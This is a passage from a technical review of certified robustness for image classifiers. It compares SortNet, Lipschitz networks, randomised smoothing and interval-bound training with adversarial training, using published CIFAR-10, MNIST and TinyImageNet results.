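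Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fix the weights as $w_i = (1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$. Suppose we keep each value with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise replace it with zero. The $k$-th largest value is then the maximum if we keep it and drop the $k-1$ larger ones, which has probability $(1-\rho)\rho^{k-1}$. For non-negative values, the weighted sum therefore equals the expected maximum. During training, they draw one random subset and take its maximum, which works much like dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off neurons.

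### Results at the two radii

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The adversarial accuracies come from a 100-step PGD attack. The first two rows use the same type of network with different training strategies. The last row adds a small ReLU network, certified with intervals, on top of SortNet.

| Network | 2/255: natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) | 8/255: natural (%) | Adversarial (%) | Certified (%) |
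|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance, original training | 60.33 | 51.55 | 50.94 | 56.80 | 36.19 | 33.30 |
| ℓ∞-distance, improved training | 60.61 | 54.28 | 54.12 | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 |
| SortNet | 65.96 | 57.03 | 56.67 | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 |
| SortNet with ReLU head | 67.72 | 57.83 | 56.94 | 54.13 | 41.58 | 39.99 |

In 2022, SortNet had lower certified accuracy than the best ReLU network at 2/255 (COLT, 60.5%) but higher than the best ReLU network in the comparison at 8/255 (34.97%). Later work raised the best ReLU results to the 65.08% and 35.84% reported in the previous section, which leaves SortNet about eight points behind at 2/255 and four and a half points ahead at 8/255.

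SortNet also loses less accuracy as the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255. Its certified accuracy drops by 16 points, compared with 29 for MTL-IBP in CTBench, and its natural accuracy drops by 11 points, compared with almost 25. One would expect this if relaxing ReLUs reduced accuracy at large radii.

Other results fit the diagnosis less well. SortNet's natural accuracy at 8/255 is 54.84%, close to MTL-IBP's 54.28%, so removing the relaxation has not restored accuracy on ordinary images. On MNIST at 0.3, SortNet certifies 93.40%, slightly less than the best ReLU networks. The original ℓ∞-distance network, also without ReLUs, certified only 33.30% at 8/255. A better training strategy raised that by almost seven points without changing the architecture, so avoiding unstable ReLUs is not enough to beat interval training.

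The networks being compared also differ in architecture, not just activation. On CIFAR-10, SortNet has six fully connected layers of 5,120 neurons, whereas CNN7 is convolutional, which suits images better. This may explain some of SortNet's deficit at 2/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the larger SortNet certifies 18.18%, well below MTL-IBP's 27.73%. ℓ∞-distance networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, so expressive power is not the limit in principle. As with the approximation theorem for interval bounds, however, training may still not find a good network.

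The Lipschitz constraint plausibly hurts performance about equally at every radius. SortNet satisfies it even at 2/255, where branch and bound could have verified a much less regular network. At 8/255, interval training constrains the network at least as severely.

### Lipschitz networks for Euclidean balls

For the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. This bound is far too large to be useful for ordinary trained networks, so designers build layers whose constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice because they preserve the length of every vector, so the product overestimates the network's true constant by little.

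Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish three ways to impose the constraint. The first adds a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, which pulls each matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second computes the matrix from free parameters; for example, $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ is orthogonal for every θ. The third has the optimiser move along the set of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used the third to train networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they report up to eight points more certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 than earlier Lipschitz networks.

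If the map from images to scores is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, a score difference changes by at most √2 times the distance moved. The certified radius is therefore

$$R(x) = \frac{\text{margin}(x)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 image on which a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of size about 0.07 changes its prediction. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

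Each image gets its own certified radius, so the same forward passes give the certified accuracy at every radius. This accuracy never rises as the radius grows, because a larger radius requires a larger margin. In the experiments described below, the GloroNet with the highest certified accuracy without generated data has a natural accuracy of 79.33% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 65.21% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

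Training can change this curve. A common loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, typically √2 times the target radius, and divides the scores by a temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces natural accuracy more. So improving certified accuracy at large radii can lower natural accuracy even when the certificate doesn't require relaxing ReLUs or searching over cases.

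These certificates depend on computing the Lipschitz constant correctly. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference implementation that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

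### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound by adding noise. It takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, restate the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, who proved that the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

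$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The theorem needs no knowledge of the classifier's weights or activations.

If $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, the radius is about 2.3σ. Doubling the noise level σ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same. But noisier images are harder to classify, so $p_A$ tends to fall as σ grows. A larger σ therefore tends to allow larger radii but reduce accuracy.

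The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network. The method instead uses a lower confidence bound computed from random samples, and this bound has a small chance of being too high. Sampling also limits the radius. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1%, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only about 0.99993 even if every sample is assigned the same class, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

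Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the smoothing certificate weakens as images get larger. In $d$ dimensions, the corners of a cube of half-width $\epsilon$ lie a Euclidean distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from its centre, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same ℓ2 radius covers only about 1.1/255. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that, even with a better noise distribution, smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

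ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are not comparable, even though researchers write both as fractions of 255. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets the attacker change one value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 levels each. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker change every value by two levels, an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255. Against an attacker who can change every pixel, GloroNet's 65.21% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is therefore a much weaker result than the similar percentage that ReLU networks reach at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

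### What generated data add

The number of training images might also limit certified accuracy. In the 2024 conference paper *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tested this by adding up to ten million generated images. The images came from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so they added no new photographs. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and the rest were real.

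The table compares each architecture's highest certified accuracy with and without generated data. LOT and GloroNet are Lipschitz networks for ℓ2.

| Network | Threat model | Real data only: certified (%) | With generated data: certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25 | 37.53 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72 | 41.78 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53 | 69.05 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21 | 68.12 |

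Retrained on real data alone, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 39.72%, close to the published 40.39%, so more than one set of experiments supports its lead over ReLU networks at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, generated data raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.2% to 17.28%.

For SortNet, the generated images seem to act mainly as a regulariser. On real data, turning off its random dropping of inputs lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated data, the best version was the one without dropping (ρ = 0), in which each neuron uses only the largest value, as in an ℓ∞-distance network. The other sorted values therefore no longer gave an advantage. Across architectures, certified accuracy also rose most where the gap between training and test accuracy shrank most.

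The gains mostly stopped at about one million generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, growing the set from 50,000 images to a million, which is more than four doublings, would add over twenty points, far more than Altstidl and colleagues observed. If both findings hold, a generated image improves certified accuracy much less than a new real one does.

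Adversarial training has gained more from generated images. Brau and colleagues report that its record on CIFAR-10 is 74% adversarial accuracy, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. The standard radius for that record is 8/255 in ℓ∞.

By contrast, generated data made results much worse in Altstidl and colleagues' initial experiments with a bound-propagation method by De Palma and colleagues. This fits the evidence from CTBench's L1 penalties that overfitting is not what limits interval-trained networks at 8/255. But the results are preliminary and cover only one method, and poor tuning might also explain them.

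### Distances between classes

If images of different classes were so close together that their cubes overlapped, robust classification would be impossible, and neither more data nor better training would help.

Let $D$ be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes in a dataset. If each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, the scores are 1-Lipschitz. On any image in the dataset, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at most $-D$, so the margin is at least $D$ and the classifier is robust up to a radius of $D/2$. Zhang and colleagues use this construction for binary data, where $D = 1$ and the radius is 1/2.

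A perfectly robust classifier of the dataset therefore exists whenever $D > 2\epsilon$, where $2\epsilon$ is 16/255 at the large radius. Two images from different classes that violated this condition would differ by at most 16 brightness levels in each of their 3,072 values, and would look nearly the same. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and reported that they exceed $2\epsilon$ at the usual radii.

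This removes one possible explanation for low accuracy at 8/255, but it guarantees little about learning, because the construction memorises the dataset, including the labels of the test images. A classifier trained only on the training images may misclassify a new one even if the classes are far apart. The distances also come from a finite sample, and a larger one could contain closer pairs of images from different classes. A modest separation may still make certified training harder, since De Bartolomeis and colleagues found more unstable neurons on their synthetic spheres as the margin shrank.

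### The claimed Bayes-error ceiling

Zhang and Sun (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, they calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They derive this limit from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. The Bayes error is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog.

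They reason that robustness requires every point in an image's neighbourhood to have that image's label. They model this by spreading each image's probability evenly over its cube, which blurs the distribution of every class. Blurring can only increase the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error of the blurred distribution is at least as high as that of the original. On two synthetic datasets at a radius of 0.15, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% and from 5.39% to 9.66%. The ceiling on robust accuracy also fell as the radius grew on every dataset they tested, so at 8/255 it would be below 67.49%.

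The proof has a gap at the step from robustness to blurring. It first requires the classifier to be correct at every point of the cube, which is a worst-case condition. It then treats the problem as fitting the blurred distribution, where a classifier can score well on average by being correct at most points.

The formula behind the 67.49% figure can also give a ceiling that is too low. For example, two equally common classes might lie on a line, one with all its inputs at 0 and the other with all its inputs at 2.5. If the radius is 1, a threshold at 1.25 classifies both correctly under every allowed change, so 100% robust accuracy is possible. Blurring spreads the classes over [−1, 1] and [1.5, 3.5]. The formula blurs them a second time, to [−2, 2] and [0.5, 4.5], and treats every point in the overlap between 0.5 and 2 as impossible to classify robustly. A quarter of the once-blurred distribution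 lies there, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. This ceiling is too low because the formula requires robustness at perturbed points as well as at real inputs.

The distributions are also hard to estimate. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each image and adds the bumps together. CIFAR-10's images are extremely sparse in 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Wide bumps can make the estimated distributions of different classes overlap even if no real images do.

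Zhang and Sun answer the objection that real datasets are well separated by pointing out that photographs lose information. They note that in one study, human annotators disagreed about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images. Some Bayes error is therefore unavoidable. But without perturbations, they estimate it at only 3.1% to 5.2% on their two image datasets, so nearly all of the supposed 32.5% loss comes from the blurring argument.

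*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends this approach to a weaker requirement that lets a small share of the allowed perturbations change the prediction. The resulting limit corresponds to the one for full robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood.

Certified results don't contradict the ceiling, since the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network at 2/255 is more than two points below it. Attacks give some evidence against it, because De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of test images, almost six points above the ceiling. If the ceiling is right, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on hundreds of those images.

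## Whether certified training also protects against attacks

Certified training might be worth using even without the proofs if its networks also withstood more attacks than adversarially trained ones. Testing this fairly requires attacking both kinds of network and comparing their adversarial accuracies. Researchers have mostly assumed that certified training does worse, because the best certified accuracies are far lower than the best adversarial accuracies from adversarial training. But certified accuracy counts only the inputs for which a verifier can prove robustness, so it can understate how well a network withstands attacks.

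Even a fair test doesn't establish how much of the regularisation used to make a network verifiable also helps against attacks. A little interval training could make the network more robust, while the larger amount needed for verification could lose more accuracy than it gains.

### A comparison on three datasets

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods: Wong and Kolter's polytope method, CROWN-IBP, the original IBP, and the faster IBP of Shi and colleagues. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and attacked them with a computationally intensive version of AutoAttack. In most tests, certified training gave lower natural and adversarial accuracy than adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, natural accuracy was up to 35 points lower and adversarial accuracy up to 20 points lower, although the radii were small.

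The table converts their robust errors on CIFAR-10 to adversarial accuracies. For each radius, it lists the certified method that resisted attacks best.

| Threat model and radius | Adversarial training (%) | Best certified method | Its adversarial accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2 | Wong and Kolter | 57.3 | 4.9 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4 | Shi and colleagues' IBP | 41.5 | 7.9 |
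| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2 | CROWN-IBP | 32.7 | −2.5 |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3 | Wong and Kolter | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| ℓ2, 18/255 | 75.4 | Wong and Kolter | 68.4 | 7.0 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2 | Wong and Kolter | 55.3 | 14.9 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4 | Wong and Kolter | 37.0 | 24.4 |

Against ℓ2 attacks, the gap between adversarial and certified training widens with each increase in radius. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it widens up to 4/255 and then reverses at 8/255, where CROWN-IBP and Shi and colleagues' IBP both resist more attacks than the adversarially trained network. Both have much lower natural accuracy, however. CROWN-IBP's is about 46% at 8/255, compared with about 76% for the adversarially trained network. On MNIST, Shi and colleagues' IBP has the highest adversarial accuracy at every ℓ∞ radius, and its lead over adversarial training grows from 0.4 points at 0.1 to almost 22 points at 0.4.

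These exceptions may be largely due to a weak baseline. De Palma and colleagues object that the methods were trained with different schedules and optimisers, and that adversarial training did much worse than in other work. On MNIST at 0.3, for example, it reached 90.5%, compared with 94.2% for Shi and colleagues' IBP. Mao and colleagues later reached 93.83% with PGD training and 95.02% with EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method.

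De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find what drives the gap, mostly on their synthetic spheres and with Wong and Kolter's polytope as the certified method. The gap grew with the radius. It also grew when the allowed perturbations could point more directly at the decision boundary, reaching 25 points in natural accuracy and 45 in adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced gaps of up to 15 and 5 points, respectively. Shrinking the margin between the spheres widened the natural accuracy gap to 30 points and the adversarial gap to 35.

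Certified training failed at large radii even with 500 training points in ten dimensions, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be the cause. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the relaxation's enlarged set can extend across the ideal decision boundary, so that training penalises the network for classifying points on the far side correctly. The same three factors also increase the number of unstable neurons, which makes the enlarged set looser.

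This is reasonable evidence about the polytope and ℓ2 attacks, but weaker evidence about ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, because the controlled tests of the radius on real images used only ℓ2 balls. In the broader comparison on CIFAR-10, the polytope's shortfall against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 4.9 points at 2/255 to 10.3 at 4/255, then fell to 7.7 at 8/255. The study also didn't include hybrid losses such as SABR and TAPS, which had already appeared.

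### CNN7 trained both ways

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with PGD, EDAC and the main certified methods, including the hybrids. The table gives natural accuracy, then adversarial accuracy. Of the certified methods, it includes only the one with the highest adversarial accuracy on each task.

| Task | PGD (%) | EDAC (%) | Best certified method | Its accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.58 / 98.95 | TAPS | 99.16 / 98.58 |
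| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 99.51 / 95.02 | TAPS | 98.56 / 94.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 89.18 / 72.42 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 78.95 / 42.48 | SABR | 52.71 / 36.11 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 46.79 / 33.16 | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 28.49 |

At the small radii, certified training does worse than both adversarial methods, by under half a point on MNIST and by almost five points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At the large radii, the best certified network is slightly ahead of PGD but trails EDAC by 0.36 points on MNIST and 6.37 on CIFAR-10.

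SABR's lead of 0.18 points over PGD at 8/255 is too small to mean much, and the PGD baseline seems to be poorly tuned. De Palma and colleagues trained the same architecture with ten-step PGD and averaged 40.14% under AutoAttack, over four points more than that baseline. Training with a single-step attack still gave them 37.76%, and De Palma's later PGD-trained network reached 41.62%. De Palma and colleagues note that Mao and colleagues regularised their adversarial baselines with an L1 penalty. Adversarial training more commonly uses weight decay, which penalises squared weights, to prevent robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, adversarial accuracy on new images falls as training continues. The training schedules also differed, so regularisation may not explain the whole difference.

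Mao and colleagues chose the certified networks' settings to maximise certified accuracy, not adversarial accuracy. When De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for adversarial accuracy, it reached 38.44% at 8/255, which is better than every certified network in CTBench but still 1.7 points below ten-step PGD.

Mao and colleagues also used different attacks on the two groups of networks. They ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks. On the certified ones, they combined PGD with the counterexamples that branch and bound finds, which they consider slightly stronger on such networks. The choice of attack can't have distorted the certified networks' scores much, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is 35.34% and its accuracy under attack is 36.11%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The adversarially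 trained networks have no useful lower bound, so a better attack might still reduce their scores.

IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.28% and its adversarial accuracy is 35.48%, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.20 points. For the other 64.52% of test images, the network either misclassifies the unperturbed image or has a known adversarial example. If EDAC's score is accurate, IBP's seven-point deficit to EDAC consists of images that IBP actually misclassifies under attack.

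Most of the images that certified networks misclassify under attack are ones they also misclassify without an attack. The IBP network classifies 48.51% of unperturbed images correctly, and it still classifies 73% of those correctly under attack. EDAC classifies 78.95% of unperturbed images correctly, but only 54% of those under attack. The images that IBP still classifies correctly may be the easy ones, so this doesn't show that IBP would make EDAC's predictions more stable.

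Both kinds of CNN7 are well below the 74% record for adversarial training that Brau and colleagues report. The record network was trained on 300 million generated images and the CNN7s on 50,000 photographs, so much of the gap may come from the data rather than from the choice between adversarial and certified training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail at large radii. A training step with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one, so many researchers prefer single-step attacks such as FGSM. A single step finds the worst image only if the loss is nearly linear across the cube. During training, the network can learn to classify FGSM images correctly while its loss bends sharply elsewhere in the cube. Its accuracy under FGSM then jumps while its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

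De Palma and colleagues reproduced this loss of robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network. They trained for 30 epochs, which is typical in research on single-step attacks. Robustness collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and was gone by the third epoch at 24/255.

They suspected that interval bounds could prevent this, because networks trained with more attack steps have lower interval losses. For CNN7 at 24/255, they measured an interval loss of 3.3 million after single-step training, 213,000 after five-step PGD and 26,000 after ten-step PGD. None of these networks is close to certifiable with intervals, but the trend suggests that the loss is closer to linear when the intervals are narrower.

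Adding an interval term to FGSM training prevented the collapse at both radii. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both worked, as did a regulariser, described below, that needs less compute. Exp-IBP worked only at settings that made the interval loss low enough for IBP to certify some images. This made its adversarial accuracy the lowest of the three methods at 8/255, but at 24/255 its accuracy was the highest.

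FGSM is a weak baseline, so De Palma and colleagues also used N-FGSM, which adds random noise from a cube twice as large as the perturbation set before taking the step. The noise prevents catastrophic overfitting at smaller radii without extra computation. On CIFAR-10 it stops doing so reliably at about 20/255, and there all three regularised methods were much more robust than N-FGSM alone. At 12/255 they had far lower adversarial accuracy than N-FGSM, but De Palma and colleagues had tuned the regularisation weights for 24/255 and reused them at every radius.

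Results on other datasets were less favourable. On CIFAR-100, the interval terms prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above but lowered average robustness at smaller radii. ELLE, a regulariser that directly encourages local linearity, did much better on CIFAR-100, although the interval methods matched or beat it on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM never collapsed on its own, but adding MTL-IBP's interval term at 12/255 caused a collapse.

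Early stopping can also avoid much of the damage. De Palma and colleagues selected the epoch at which the network was most accurate under a 50-step attack on held-out images. For N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, this raised adversarial accuracy from 10.34% to 12.80%, still below the 15.88% that Exp-IBP reached without early stopping. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it raised N-FGSM's adversarial accuracy from 2.20% to 4.34%, slightly more than either interval method reached.

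The same effect appears in networks from the certified training literature. Many hybrid losses use a crude single-step attack with an oversized step. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on this attack alone and compared it with the best published networks whose loss also included an interval term.

| Task | Single-step attack alone: adversarial (%) | Best with an interval term: adversarial (%) |
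|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.84 | 98.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00 | 94.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46 | 69.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00 | 36.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92 | 28.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the interval term lowers accuracy by about five percentage points at 2/255 but prevents training from failing at 8/255. The benefit at 8/255 makes the term look more useful than it is, though, because N-FGSM reaches 37.76% accuracy at that radius without it.

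### ForwAbs

Interval bounds roughly double the cost of a single-step attack's network evaluations, so De Palma and colleagues designed a cheaper penalty called ForwAbs. It adds to the attack loss a multiple λ of

$$\mathbf{1}^\top \bar\delta, \qquad \bar\delta = 2\epsilon\, |W_K|\,|W_{K-1}| \cdots |W_1|\, \mathbf{1}.$$

This is the sum of the output interval widths that IBP would compute if every neuron were active. A ReLU never widens an interval, so the actual IBP widths are never larger. In the earlier two-neuron network, the penalty is 8ε before multiplying by λ. At a radius of 0.2, this is 1.6, while the actual IBP width is 1.5 because one neuron is unstable.

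The penalty multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then adds up the products. One forward pass computes it, with the weights replaced by their absolute values and the ReLUs removed. The input doesn't appear in the formula, so the penalty depends on the training images only through batch normalisation. De Palma and colleagues found that even a strong L1 penalty could not lower the interval loss by a similar amount.

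ForwAbs takes only slightly longer to train than N-FGSM. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP take slightly less time than five-step PGD. Ten-step PGD takes almost twice as long as five-step PGD.

Adversarial accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. For a five-layer version of CNN7, De Palma and colleagues first chose a coefficient that let IBP certify many images but left adversarial accuracy low. A coefficient a billion times smaller gave higher adversarial accuracy. In that network, at least, the regularisation that let IBP certify many images was far stronger than was needed for robustness.

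### The effect of depth

Shallower networks benefit more from interval regularisation. The table gives adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 after the 30-epoch schedule, next to each network's average interval loss before training.

| Network | Initial interval loss | Exp-IBP (%) | ForwAbs (%) | PGD, 5 steps (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
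| CNN7 | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| Five-layer CNN | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

Exp-IBP improves as the network gets shallower, and on the five-layer network it matches ten-step PGD. It takes about half as much computation to train because it uses only a single-step attack. De Palma and colleagues attribute the trend to the initial interval loss. A deep network has to give up more of what it could otherwise learn to narrow its intervals to a useful width.

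The same numbers show why MTL-IBP is difficult to use on deep networks. Suppose the attack loss is 2 and the interval loss is 2.2 × 10¹⁶. Exp-IBP takes a weighted geometric mean, so with its tuned weight of 0.02 the combined loss is about 4.2. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum, so even with its tuned weight of 10⁻⁸ the combined loss is about 220 million. De Palma and colleagues therefore increased its weight and radius gradually from zero, and they left it out of their later experiments because it was so sensitive.

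### Longer training and larger radii

De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN7 for 160 epochs, with the gradual ramp-up that certified training normally uses. The table shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack.

| Method | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | 24/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 |
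| PGD, 5 steps | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 |
| ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 |
| IBP | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 |

At 8/255, IBP's adversarial accuracy is almost eleven points below that of ten-step PGD. At 16/255 and 24/255, IBP has the highest adversarial accuracy in the table, although it trains without attacks. Almost all of that accuracy is provable. At 24/255, interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of images, and 16.73% withstand AutoAttack. PGD's 15.14% is only an upper estimate of its true robust accuracy, so IBP's real lead may be larger.

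IBP's lead over PGD is nevertheless fragile. It is 0.59 points at 16/255, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and 1.59 points at 24/255, where they don't. But ten-step PGD did better on the same network with the short schedule, reaching 16.03%, which leaves IBP only 0.7 points ahead of the best PGD result. Increasing the number of steps from five to ten also improved PGD by 3.67 points at 24/255, so more steps or a better attack might improve it further.

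IBP may also have room to improve, since its 29.43% at 8/255 is more than five points below the certified accuracy that Shi and colleagues reached with the same architecture and number of epochs.

All these networks are close to useless at 24/255, where always predicting one class would give 10% accuracy. IBP's average interval loss is 2.22, barely below the 2.30 of a network that gives every class the same score. IBP's natural accuracy is 23.51%, compared with 39.99% for ten-step PGD, so a user who expects some images to be unattacked would probably prefer the PGD network.

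IBP's advantage over adversarial training also disappears on CIFAR-100. At a radius of 24/255, ten-step PGD reaches 6.15% adversarial accuracy, five-step PGD 5.52%, ForwAbs 4.31% and IBP 3.78%. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, and they suspect that deeper networks may also lack the capacity to keep intervals narrow on such a hard dataset. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on the radius.

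### Corrupted images

Certified training might also help with damage that no attacker designed, such as blur or sensor noise. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the digits, and on CIFAR-10-C, a similar set for CIFAR-10. None of the networks had been trained on these corruptions. Each network's score was its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its natural accuracy.

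Adversarial and certified training both helped with local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than ordinary training when the whole image changed, for example in brightness or contrast. This would be expected, since both methods train on small changes to each pixel and a brightness shift can move every pixel far outside that range.

Certified and adversarial training sometimes helped with different corruptions. On MNIST-C, certified training did better on images reduced to their edges, and adversarial training on images with an added stripe. The training radius usually made little difference, and networks with higher certified accuracy did not consistently handle corruption better. Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training often regularises more than such corruptions require.

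Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy makes certified networks look better on CIFAR-10. If the MTL-IBP network for 8/255 kept 95% of its natural accuracy on some corruption, it would classify about 52% of the corrupted images correctly. The ordinarily trained CNN7 would classify as many correctly if it kept only 57% of its natural accuracy. A network can therefore score higher on this measure while making more mistakes on corrupted images.

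### Separating robustness from provability

Some regularisation evidently helps against attacks without making a network's robustness provable. At a radius of 24/255, ForwAbs raised the adversarial accuracy of N-FGSM from 0.23% to 14.39%, but IBP could certify only 0.46% of images. Wei and colleagues report that controlling neuron variance during adversarial training balanced natural and robust accuracy better than their baselines did.

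At 8/255, proofs seem to require much more regularisation than robustness does. De Palma and colleagues found that Exp-IBP resisted attacks best with a weight of 0.005 on the interval term, whereas the published networks tuned for proofs use 0.5. The lower weight gave 76.30% natural and 38.44% adversarial accuracy, but interval bounds certified nothing. The best published network with the higher weight has an adversarial accuracy of 36.50%. If these networks differed only in the weight, making it a hundred times larger would have made the proofs possible and lowered adversarial accuracy by about two points. Natural accuracy would have fallen much more, since networks with such weights classify little more than half of unperturbed images correctly.

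At 24/255, the two needs seem to coincide. Exp-IBP reached its highest adversarial accuracy at a weight of 0.75, and plain IBP, equivalent to a weight of 1, did better still. But neither comparison was controlled. The networks at 8/255 came from different studies with different attacks and schedules, and at 24/255 the interval term may have compensated for a weak training attack.

The sweep of weights suggested earlier could separate the regularisation that robustness needs from the extra that only certification needs. It would train one architecture with Exp-IBP at several radii, varying only the weight and the radius. At each radius, one weight would give the highest true robust accuracy and another, probably larger, would give the highest certified accuracy. Regularisation beyond the first weight would help only with certification. If the two weights met as the radius grew, robustness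 would also need the heavy regularisation used at large radii.

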